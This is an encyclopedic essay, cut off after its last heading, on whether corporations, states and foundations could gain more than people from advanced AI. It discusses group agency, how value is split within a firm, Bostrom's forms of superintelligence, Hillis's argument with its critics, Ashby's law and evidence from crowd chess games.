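# Whether corporations and other collective systems, rather than individual people, could gain most from advanced AI

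## What it would mean for an organisation to gain more from AI than people do

Most forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe the winners and losers as groups of people, such as workers and investors, or rich countries and poor ones. A smaller number of writers think the largest gains could go to firms, states and other organisations, which would become richer or more powerful while the people in and around them gained less or became worse off.

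The idea that organisations are contenders alongside people is older than current AI. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that two kinds of intelligent being already live on the planet, individual humans and corporate entities, and rated the danger of a robot takeover as very small. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, takes nearly the opposite view of companies, that they are aggregations of humans and that anyone who traces their decisions back far enough finds human agents and shareholders. If that is right, "the firm gained" just means "some people gained", and the only remaining question is which people.

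Some of this dispute depends on facts we don't have yet. AI agents could take over much of a firm's work and decision-making, which might make its decisions harder to trace to a person. But a surprising amount of the dispute is about what "gain" means. Two people can agree about every payment a firm makes and still disagree about whether the firm itself gained anything.

### Agents, legal persons and owners

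*Collective system* is the loosest term in the debate. It covers any arrangement whose behaviour comes from many members acting together, including firms, states, foundations and markets. Trading in wheat, for example, produces a price that no single trader chose and that nobody thinks the market itself wanted.

A *group agent* is an organisation that has something like beliefs and goals, and acts on them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some. An airline that forecasts cheap fuel, aims to win the Atlantic routes and orders long-range aircraft fits the same definition, and no single employee has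 to know the whole plan. List's examples of group agents include firms, courts, universities, churches and entire states. List excludes workers on strike because, although they coordinate, the agency stays with the individual workers.

List's argument for taking this literally draws on the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating each one as a single rational actor, and scholars of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union. If those explanations only work by referring to the firm's goals, that is a provisional reason to think the firm really has them. A sceptic might reply that a detailed enough account of the individual managers, directors and shareholders would explain everything the firm did. That seems a fair worry in principle, but in practice hardly anyone writes such an account, and List claims only a provisional justification.

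A *legal person* is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts and sue, including humans and companies. Legal personhood is separate from agency. A dormant shell company that owns a flat is a legal person but has no views, while a smuggling ring makes plans and carries them out but can't register a boat in its own name. List notes that legal personhood is also not moral personhood, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the legal agency of collectives as less contentious than their moral agency.

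The term *residual claimant* comes from the economics of the firm. An organisation promises most of the parties it deals with payments, such as wages, interest or invoiced sums, that are fixed or depend on some measure of performance. Its revenue is less predictable. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) defines the residual claimants as those who have the right to the difference between revenue and the promised payments, and who therefore carry the risk. In an ordinary company, these are the shareholders. LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm* describes ownership as this right combined with the right to control the firm. If AI sharply raises revenue while wages, interest and invoices stay as agreed, the whole increase goes to the residual claimants.

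### Three senses of "primary beneficiary"

The *primary beneficiary* of AI is whoever gets the largest share of the gains. Those gains could be in assets, in achieving goals or in welfare.

In the assets sense, an organisation gains when it holds the new income and property. This is the easiest sense to check, because accountants already measure income and property. An organisation only has to be a legal person to gain in this way.

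In the goals sense, an organisation gains when AI advances its goals and gives it more power to decide what happens. A government that uses AI to watch a border or catch tax evaders can gain a great deal in this sense without a larger treasury. An organisation must be a group agent to gain in this sense. The wheat market has no goals, so it cannot gain in this sense however much wheat is traded.

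In the welfare sense, an organisation gains from AI if the organisation is itself better off, as a person is after recovering from an illness. Being a registered company or having a business plan doesn't obviously give an organisation welfare of its own. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2016) uses a theory of consciousness to draw conclusions about the normative status of groups.

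An organisation often gains in one of these senses but not in another. A charity that spends every dollar it receives on mosquito nets and uses AI to choose the villages can advance its goals while its bank balance stays at zero. A family company can pile up cash while its managers forget what the founder wanted the business to be. A corporate lawyer can say that a company owns a trillion dollars and still find it absurd to say that the company is happier for it. The fear that people will lose control of the economy doesn't depend on the welfare sense, because a company with no feelings can still outbid a family for land.

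Critics who care about different kinds of gain will also judge the same outcome differently. If an organisation that feels nothing has a vast fortune and helps nobody with it, someone who thinks that only welfare counts will see the fortune as waste rather than a gain for the organisation, while someone who cares about power will see it as the thing to worry about.

### Following $100 through a firm

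Suppose a firm that prepares tax returns starts using AI agents, and its service gets faster and more accurate. Over a year, its customers would be willing to pay $100 more in total for the new service than for the old one, so the new value is $100. This figure and the split below are invented, and for simplicity the split treats every payment as pure gain to whoever receives it.

Rival firms keep the price from rising by the full $100. It rises by $60, so customers keep $40 of value they do not pay for, which economists call consumer surplus. Of the firm's $60, $15 goes to suppliers, mainly the company that rents out the AI model. Staff get raises worth $10, and a bank gets $5 in interest on the loan that paid for the installation. That leaves $30 of profit. The tax office takes $6, the board pays $14 to shareholders as dividends, and the last $10 stays in the firm's reserves.

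| Where the money goes | People own the shares | A foundation owns the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $40 | $40 |
| Suppliers | $15 | $15 |
| Workers | $10 | $10 |
| Lenders | $5 | $5 |
| Tax office | $6 | $6 |
| Dividends | $14, to people | $14, to the foundation |
| Firm's reserves | $10 | $10 |
| Leftover to which some person has an owner's claim | $24 | $0 |

The firm's gain could be measured as the $60 that passed through its accounts, the $24 left after tax or the $10 left after dividends. There is also a case for zero, because the shareholders own the firm, including its reserves, so the $10 should show up in the value of their shares. Crediting the shareholders with $24 and the firm with another $10 counts the same $10 twice, giving $110 of gains from $100 of value. Quite a lot of loose talk about companies "capturing" the benefits of AI double-counts in this way.

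On these numbers, the customers are the primary beneficiary. But $26 went to the suppliers, the bank and the tax office, which are also organisations, with their own staff, obligations and perhaps owners. To show that people eventually receive the whole gain, someone would have to trace the money through these organisations too. The entries can also be negative. If the firm uses the AI to dismiss staff, who lose $30 in pay, the other parties have $130 to share, and some of their gain comes from the workers' lost pay.

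Lieberman, Garcia-Castro and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Measuring Value Creation and Appropriation in Firms*, developed a method for estimating a firm's new value and dividing it among its stakeholders, and applied it to major US airlines and global carmakers. The split varied greatly, and shareholders typically received only a small proportion of the value created, so $24 may be generous. Balasubramanian, Lieberman and Testoni (2025), in *The Value-Sharing Diamond*, followed 16 airlines over four decades and found that several groups of stakeholders shared the gains, while capital bore most of the losses. Similarly, if the tax-return firm's AI installation failed, the AI supplier would still collect its fee and the bank its interest, but the shareholders would be poorer. Airlines compete hard on price, though, and an industry with two or three sellers might leave much less for customers.

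A foundation could instead own all the shares. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, describe foundations of this type as self-governing entities without owners. They are not unusual in Denmark, where *Industrial Foundations and Danish Society* (2023) listed two foundation-owned companies, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group A. P. Moller-Maersk, as the two largest by market value.

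The customers still have their $40, and the workers, suppliers, bank and tax office are in the same position as before. But the $24 is now the foundation's, because it receives the dividend and owns the company that holds the reserves. No one owns the foundation. Fama and Jensen say that nonprofits in general have no residual claims, because nobody has a sellable right to their leftover cash. The argument that reduced the firm's gain to zero therefore doesn't apply here. In the assets sense, an organisation has gained $24, and counting this gain does not count any money twice.

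People may well get the money later. If the charter requires the board to pay for medical research, scientists and patients will benefit because the board decided to spend money on them, not because they own anything. If the charter requires the board only to keep the company strong, the $24 could go back into the business every year for as long as the business lasts. In both cases AI has advanced the foundation's goals, but it is still unclear whether the foundation is better off in the way a patient would be.

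The importance of this example depends on how common such owners are. They are rare worldwide, according to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), because private individuals ultimately own most companies. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2026) attribute a large share of the world's economic activity to the wider category of nonprofit business, which operates in industries ranging from beer brewing to AI.

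### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Arguments that organisations will gain most often lean on a further claim, that organisations are already a kind of superintelligence. The vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which separates three forms. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote the definitions:

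- A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and its performance as a whole, over a wide range of general fields, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, uses an internet search to show how thinking faster differs from adding people. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. Extra members help most when a job splits into parts that people can do at the same time, but they also add communication overhead. Higher-quality intelligence is a third kind of advantage, closer to the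 gap between humans and other animals.

Organisations could resemble the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, says corporations come closest to it, since a company can design every part of a smartphone when no single person could. A collective superintelligence improves when someone adds members or organises them better, which firms do when they hire or restructure. But firms are not fast. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief taking chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may step in, but no faster than anyone else would, and any intelligence the company contributed went into training and procedures months or years earlier.

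Whether today's organisations meet Bostrom's definition or only resemble it depends on the phrase "any current cognitive system". If a large company is itself a current cognitive system, it can't vastly outstrip itself, and no organisation that existed when Bostrom wrote could qualify. If the phrase covers only individual minds, large companies could arguably qualify. AISafety.info takes the strict reading and says Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups.

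*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The paper compares a group of that size to a large corporation, so an ordinary company cannot be superintelligent by this definition. But it also allows that one superintelligence might consist of millions of AI instances working in parallel, which resembles an organisation with AI members. A company that doesn't meet the definition now could therefore meet it if AI replaced its staff.

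*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as saying that each form of superintelligence is directly good at different tasks, but any of them could eventually produce the others. A group of ordinary human minds working at ordinary speed might build a machine that is faster or better than any of its members. AI companies are organisations set up to try this.

### Four positions

Writers defend four main positions, some of which are compatible. Some argue that organisations are already superintelligent, so advanced AI would strengthen something that outclasses individual people today. Others reply that they are not, because a firm does many human-sized tasks at once without thinking faster or more deeply than its best members. A third group expects institutions to stop needing people, and to stop serving them, once AI can do the work they now depend on humans for. A fourth holds that people will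 remain the final owners, since firms sell to people and, with a few exceptions such as foundations, ultimately belong to them.

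## The case that corporations and states are already superintelligent

The idea that organisations already outclass individual people has roots in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs, "it matters little that their raw material is flesh and blood". He counted armies, corporations, government bureaus and big laboratories as machines in this sense. He worried that a machine can do exactly what someone asked for and still ruin them, and he thought a corporation could be as dangerous as the wish-granting paw in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a father wishes for a sum of money, and it arrives as a consolation payment from the company whose factory has just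 killed his son.

This is still some distance from superintelligence. Wiener was partly replying to a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who had imagined a governing machine that would make the state the best-informed player in every contest. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He expected the trouble to come from people who used it to control others, which implies that those people would be the ones to gain.

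A more ambitious version applies the standard argument about AI risk to large companies. According to that argument, a clever enough machine will recognise that more intelligence helps with almost any goal, so it will improve itself, and it could do terrible damage if its goals differ from ours. Economists already model companies as having preferences. Companies also hire analysts and buy computers to make better decisions, and some of them do AI research, so they are already paying to become more intelligent. The obvious objection is that no company beats the best humans at everything. A defender can reply that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that an oil company doesn't need to write good poetry. But by that standard a chess program would also be superintelligent, since it beats every human at everything its goal requires, and hardly anyone would call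 it that.

Kuipers sets a lower bar, using a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent: anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads of its staff. It reasons partly by procedure, as when one person proposes a decision and others check it against the company's goals before the company acts. Kuipers's main evidence that a large corporation is a separate agent is that Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and Apple were the same agent. Kuipers grants that the firing also looks like office politics among managers, but answers that office politics may be how a corporation decides, much as competing signals between neurons settle what a brain does. Both descriptions fit the facts. The firing shows that Jobs did not control Apple, but some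 other group of people may well have.

Kuipers thinks corporations are worse than people in some ways. They lack consciousness, and therefore a conscience. They also lack imagination, which is why Apple needed someone like Jobs to picture products that did not exist yet. Their advantages are wealth and time. A corporation has no fixed lifespan, so it can collect compound interest for longer than any human investor, and competition eliminates corporations that fail to guard their wealth. Kuipers also argues that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the corporation's own assets, because the company would be in danger if many shareholders sold their shares. That seems hasty, because a shareholder who sells gets the money from the buyer, and the company's bank balance doesn't change. Dividends do take money out of the company, which is how $14 of the tax-return firm's profit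 reached its owners.

In December 2017 two science fiction writers took the idea to a wider audience. Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk from that month, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A brewer and an insurer sell different things, but each has to bring in revenue or go bust, so they end up with a goal in common that has nothing to do with beer or insurance. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, found it ironic that people were discussing how to make superintelligent machines friendly when, as Chiang put it, society had "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics". (Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that the parallels don't match.)

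The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that modern states and corporations resemble machines because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common apart from being prosperous, so a similar blueprint must work for very different people. Earlier political and economic models were much harder to transplant. Runciman calls the resulting jump in wealth and life expectancy "the First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a coming transformation by AI, and points out that states and corporations went on to build AI.

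### Hillis's argument, step by step

The computer scientist Daniel Hillis has made the most detailed case. In his talk *Emergences* (2019), he describes corporations and nation states as intelligences that are far more powerful than people in some respects and much weaker in others. They are hybrids of people and the technology that connects them.

The argument begins with the claim that people set up corporations to serve their own goals, but a corporation doesn't exactly serve the goals of its founders, shareholders, employees or customers. Hillis makes the same point about governments in an earlier essay, *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), and says that no intelligent chief executive believes their company efficiently serves its shareholders.

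"Not exactly" is a low standard, though. Six friends choosing a restaurant together may settle on one that none of them ranked first, but that does not show that the group has a preference of its own. Hillis's example is the growth of conspiracy groups on Facebook, which resulted from the company's business model without Mark Zuckerberg or anyone else there deciding on it. But this growth looks like a side effect rather than a goal, since there is no sign that Facebook was steering towards it. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths offered a better candidate in the discussion, drawing on the technology critic Tristan Harris. Facebook's feed captures attention, which earns money, which pays for a feed that captures more attention. If this cycle continues after the engineers and managers have changed, it is reasonable to call capturing attention a goal of the organisation.

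Hillis also argues that corporations used to become less efficient as they grew, because they couldn't hold together. At one point it took skyscrapers full of people whose whole job was to telephone others in the same company. Computers took over that work, and in the year before the talk the first two companies reached a value of a trillion dollars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had been enormous without any computers. Hillis answered that it was big but loosely coordinated. Brooks then remembered that schooling had served the company as a kind of information technology. Its clerks had all learned to write and calculate the same way, so any clerk could replace any other. This seems to help Hillis's argument more than it hurts it, since the largest firm of its age also depended on a new way of handling information.

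Hillis says software is also making it harder for employees to ignore a company policy that is unkind or makes no sense in a particular case, because the policy is now built into the machines and the person at the desk can't solve the customer's problem even if they want to. This may be the most original step in the argument. Small acts of disobedience were one way ordinary human judgement got into large organisations, and code can remove them without anyone deciding that it should. Humans as a whole don't necessarily lose control, though. A manager can change a software rule in every branch overnight, so some of the discretion employees lost may have passed to managers.

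Organisations then use their abilities to influence government. A corporation can follow the details of every bill going through Congress, which no individual can do, and Hillis thinks governments increasingly respond to corporations over people as a result. The political scientist Robert Axelrod added that this comes with size, since a huge restaurant chain might try to rewrite the restaurant regulations but a small restaurant won't. Stross describes a related problem, regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to regulate it. Governments need regulators who understand complicated technology, and most of the people who do have worked in the industry. Regulation can still constrain large companies, including carmakers. Stross credits it with making cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts were not standard.

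The last step is a feedback loop in which organisations, already very good at gathering resources, spend some of them on computing and AI, which makes them better at gathering more. Hillis points out that corporations or states usually pay the power bills for large-scale AI. The "runaway AI" that people fear would therefore be the artificial brain of an organisation that already has money, staff and goals, rather than a machine acting alone. Hillis concludes that people should work out how to control corporations now, before trying to write laws for hypothetical robots.

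Such a loop runs faster when the organisation keeps more of each gain. In the invented example of the tax-return firm, AI created $100 of value but only $10 stayed in the firm's reserves, so the firm could not spend most of the gain on more computing. A monopolist would keep more. Hillis gives no figures for any real company and accepts that there will be limits on how much money, attention and electric power organisations can get, so his argument suggests that runaway growth is possible but does not establish that it will happen.

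### What Ashby's law shows

Hillis uses the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that no founder, shareholder or employee controls a corporation. As Hillis states the law, you can only control something if you have as many states as it has. A corporation is vastly more complicated than a person, so no individual can control one.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents the law as a game. A disturbance makes a move, a regulator sees the move and replies, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator wants the outcome to stay the same whatever the disturbance does. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and the regulator has only 3 possible replies, and suppose that any one reply gives a different outcome against each disturbance. A regulator who always gave the same reply would get 12 different outcomes. By using all three replies well, the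 regulator can cut this to 4, because 12 divided by 3 is 4, and no amount of cleverness will cut it further. Ashby measures variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{replies}}$$

With logarithms to base 2, the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, which again means four outcomes. The law is a theorem about tables, so no experiment on a real company could refute it, but people can still dispute how a company fits into the table.

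Hillis's paraphrase is inaccurate in one respect. The law is about the number of disturbances a regulator has to block, and Ashby says explicitly that the size of a system is not the real source of difficulty. A firm with 100,000 employees can be in an astronomical number of states, but most of the differences between them, such as who sits at which desk, don't matter to the owner. Many disturbances also repeat or occur together, so the number that need separate responses can be much smaller than it looks. And a regulator who will accept a range of outcomes needs fewer responses than one who insists on a single result.

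Ashby's discussion of control is a bigger problem for Hillis. It adds a third party, a controller, who chooses the target and leaves the regulator to reach it. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances. Suppose the 12 disturbances are things that can stop a chain's shops from opening on time, and the chief executive knows how to deal with 3 of them. The executive hires managers who can deal with all 12 and tells them to have every shop open by nine. The managers supply the variety that Ashby's law requires, while the executive still chooses the opening time and can change it to ten.

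Someone with only one person's capacity to regulate can still decide where a whole country goes. People commonly said that Hitler had total control over Germany. Ashby answered that, as far as regulation went, Hitler's control was "just 1 man-power, and no more" under the law of requisite variety. Even if that is right, Hitler's choice of goals was catastrophic for millions of people.

So Ashby's law shows that nobody controls every detail of a large firm. Hillis would need to argue that the managers are bad regulators or don't obey to show that nobody controls its direction. That argument has some merit, because managers have their own careers to think about and are often the people who report on whether the target was met. Hillis also mentions that heads of state constantly express frustration at how much people imagine they can fix. But these are arguments about incentives and information,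 and Ashby's theorem doesn't support them. Ashby also notes that a small regulator facing a large system can choose where to use its limited capacity. For example, a chief executive who can't read every contract can still sell the division that signs them.

AI could shift this balance in either direction. An owner with a thousand AI agents to read contracts can respond to far more than an owner with a secretary. But the firm's departments and its rivals would also have agents, and would produce more for the owner to respond to.

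### Gopnik's objection

In the discussion of Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik agreed that corporations and states are superhuman agents with power and goals of their own, but objected that people had benefited from them. She dated these agents to industrialisation and said that people have since become healthier, have fewer accidents and, on average, get more of what they want. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to conflict with people's.

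Hillis replied that it was "a matter of power balance". Humans still have some influence over organisations' aims, but recent technology has done more to help large corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them. If so, a good record from when people had more influence would be a poor guide to the future. Hillis went further and said there were very few examples of these technologies working to an individual's advantage, which is hard to believe when people use them to look up symptoms and find jobs.

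Gopnik asked how the present differed from Josiah Wedgwood's pottery business in 1780. Hillis said that Google can set a policy and check that everybody follows it, and Gopnik replied that Wedgwood's generation had invented factories for exactly that reason. Hillis eventually realised that they were dating the change differently. Gopnik was asking about the last few years, whereas Hillis's "now" included the railways and the telegraph.

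That clears up the confusion, but it also weakens Hillis's reply. If the transition started with the telegraph, much of the improvement in health happened during the transition and is evidence about how it affects people. Hillis doesn't really dispute this. Near the end of the discussion, Hillis compares people to single cells that became part of larger bodies. The cells lost the ability to reproduce on their own, but Hillis thinks they were generally better off.

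Two other participants gave reasons to find Gopnik's history less comforting. Seth Lloyd, an engineer and physicist, said that life expectancy, nutrition and average height in England fell between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside to work ninety hours a week in factories. If so, several generations lived and died before the benefits arrived, and an average over the whole period hides their losses. Griffiths addressed technology companies' usual defence that they are only doing what businesses have always done, but better. In machine learning, a system optimised too well for its target can go wrong in ways that a less capable one would not, so engineers deliberately limit it, a practice called regularisation. Griffiths suggested that companies' incompetence used to limit them in a similar way, which protected society. For example, an advertiser who is superb at capturing attention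 might take up most of a teenager's evening, while a mediocre one is only a nuisance.

Gopnik's history is compatible with the claim that organisations have gained most, because people can live longer while corporations gain even more assets and power to get their way. It counts against the further assumption that people must lose what organisations gain.

### A hopeful version

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), by three researchers in a Google team, starts from nearly the same picture but is much more optimistic. It argues that every previous leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could.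 The essay's example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what they do for the wider economy, in a system that is "functionally more intelligent than he was".

The claim depends heavily on the word "functionally". The accounts could coordinate grain across a city, which the scribe could not, but only the scribe could tell a joke or notice that a neighbour was ill. The example makes a good case that institutions can do things no member can, but a weaker case that they are more intelligent in general.

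Evans and colleagues also find something like a group debate inside single AI models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps contain different points of view that question and correct one another. In earlier work on two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the researchers strengthened this conversational style and concluded that it was a cause of the models' better accuracy on hard problems. The style appeared without anyone training for it, when the models were rewarded only for correct answers. This is decent evidence that argument helps reasoning, even inside one model, but it would take experiments on teams to show whether a team of separate AI agents does better than a single good one.

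Evans and colleagues argue that the next leap will come from mixtures of people and AI agents, which they call centaurs. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people, and the arrangement could change several times a day. Agents can also copy themselves, give parts of a problem to the copies and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of humans to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They see this as a much larger version of what corporations and states already do, which is to act with a collective agency that no member fully controls.

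This view leads Evans and colleagues to a different idea of safety. Developers have mainly tried to make AI systems behave well by training each model on human feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on courts, markets and bureaucracies with defined roles and rules, rather than on everyone being virtuous. Evans and colleagues want equivalent institutions for AI that check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Otherwise, they argue, a financial regulator would be relying on business school graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders in collusion.

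Hillis's account of lobbying raises a problem for this plan. The labour department gets its budget and powers from a legislature, and if companies are already better than citizens at influencing legislatures, they will influence how good the auditing AI is allowed to be. The auditor could also suffer regulatory capture, since the people who know how to build it may well come from the companies it will audit. The proposal probably works best where the state is still strong enough to impose it.

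Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the loop, with people and AI agents filling different roles in the same institutions. But they also say that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Runciman sees the same quality in modern states and corporations, which can function regardless of who works in them. Such an institution could keep running with an AI agent in every role, so reserving any role for people would require a separate rule.

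## The case that corporations are not superintelligent

Sceptics agree with Hillis and Kuipers that companies can do things no person can. But they deny that companies are better than people at most kinds of thinking, as a superintelligent machine would be.

Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft would have had little such advantage in the board game Go in 2010, when computers still played much worse than professionals. It could have picked its strongest player or hired one, but its tens of thousands of other employees would have added very little, and the world champion would probably have beaten all of them together.

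Dividing work among specialists gives a company a much wider range of skills than any of its members has, but it doesn't necessarily make the company better than they are at problems that can't be divided. Specialists can work separately on an aircraft's wings, engines and electronics, but a Go move depends on the whole board at once. Similarly, AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and even Einstein needed a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to find the right geometry. Still, it's hard to see how the ten thousand would have divided up the work.

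### Picking the best of many ideas

When a problem cannot be divided into parts, a company can still ask everyone for a solution and use the best one. That solution will be better than most individuals would produce, but it will always be one that a single member could think of.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each person contributes one idea independently. The expected quality of the best of *n* ideas, in standard deviations above the average, is

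$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at quality x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an idea is worse than x. The formula adds up the cases in which one person's idea has quality x and the other *n* − 1 people's ideas are all worse. The last column below assumes an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| People asked | Best idea, in standard deviations above average | Score |
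|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 139 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 164 |

Going from 100 people to 10,000 multiplies the wage bill by 100 but improves the score only about half as much as the first 100 people did. Asking everyone on Earth raises the score to 164, the highest it can get by adding people.

Real companies should do worse than this. Colleagues read the same reports and often went to the same universities, so their ideas are similar. If half the variation in quality comes from something they all share, the best of 100 ideas is about 1.8 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5, and even the best of 10,000 is only 2.7 above.

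Someone also has to recognise the best idea. If the boss's ratings correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the idea the boss picks from 100 independent ones will be only about 1.25 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge could do as well with six ideas. In 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game with the help of a move that a professional commentator first took for a mistake. A company playing Go by committee would probably have rejected that move if a junior employee had suggested it.

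But the model assumes that the value of ideas follows a bell curve. If ideas are more like start-up investments, where a few are worth more than all the others combined, a bigger pool helps much more. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for example, asking a hundred times as many people makes the best idea about ten times as valuable.

Companies can also bypass the boss's judgement when they have another way to test an idea. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI has used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. With such a checker, a company can accept a proof that none of its staff would have thought of or believed, but there is no equivalent for checking a marketing plan.

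The biggest omission is that people combine ideas. One engineer's bad design may contain the part that fixes another's, and the result can be better than what either proposed.

### What happened when crowds played chess champions

Chess offers some of the best evidence on how much people can achieve by combining their ideas. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, widely considered the best player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the other side's moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

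Voting alone had worked badly in 1996, when Anatoly Karpov, an earlier world champion, easily beat an internet crowd. Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, set up a discussion forum and recruited four teenage players to recommend moves. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected everyone's analysis in a single tree of possible continuations and updated it whenever someone found a flaw. On move 10 she persuaded 53% of the voters to try a move that nobody had played in any recorded game. The voters then followed her recommendation on every move up to the 50th. On move 18 the other three advisers all preferred a different move, but her choice, which came from the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, won by 43% to 35%.

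*Kasparov versus the World*, a 2007 essay, argues that this made the team stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. If so, the best-of-*n* model badly underestimates a well-organised group. Krush was not the strongest player involved, but she knew more of the arguments than the stronger players did. The game also weakens the claim that board games don't divide into parts, because different people could explore different continuations.

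According to Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery*, a review of a book on networked science, the team made its 51st move after someone had compromised the voting system, and that move gave Kasparov an advantage that he turned into a win 11 moves later. It's unclear how the game would have ended with honest votes. Kasparov had also consulted two other players at times, and the team had used chess software, so the game wasn't a clean contest between one person and a crowd.

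More recent crowds have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, beat around 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). A year later, some 143,000 players held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a game that lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The crowd had five coaches. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that 35% voted for a fifth move that would have lost a piece, and that it fell only 700 votes short of being chosen. Carlsen had also drawn a similar game against an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11.

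None of these crowds beat the champion, whereas a superintelligent player would win easily. Drawing with Carlsen was still remarkable for a crowd of mostly ordinary players, and a company ought to do better than a crowd because it can pay and train its people.

### Are some groups intelligent in general?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested whether groups show the same pattern. They brought 699 people into the laboratory in groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and negotiating. A single factor explained more than 40% of the differences in performance. It was only weakly related to the members' average or highest individual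 intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, took turns more evenly in conversation, or included more women.

Researchers later disagreed about what this meant. Credé and Howardson (2017) re-analysed earlier data and found weak support for a general factor. In three new studies with 312 people, Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women. Riedl and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found good support for the factor. They concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill.

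The dispute matters to companies deciding whether to spend money on more intelligent staff or on better meetings, but it matters less to the question of superintelligence. The factor measures whether a group that beats other groups at one task also beats them at the next, and one very able person could still beat all of those groups. A four-person team solving puzzles for an afternoon is also a poor model of a large corporation such as Boeing.

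### Beliefs, plans and purposes

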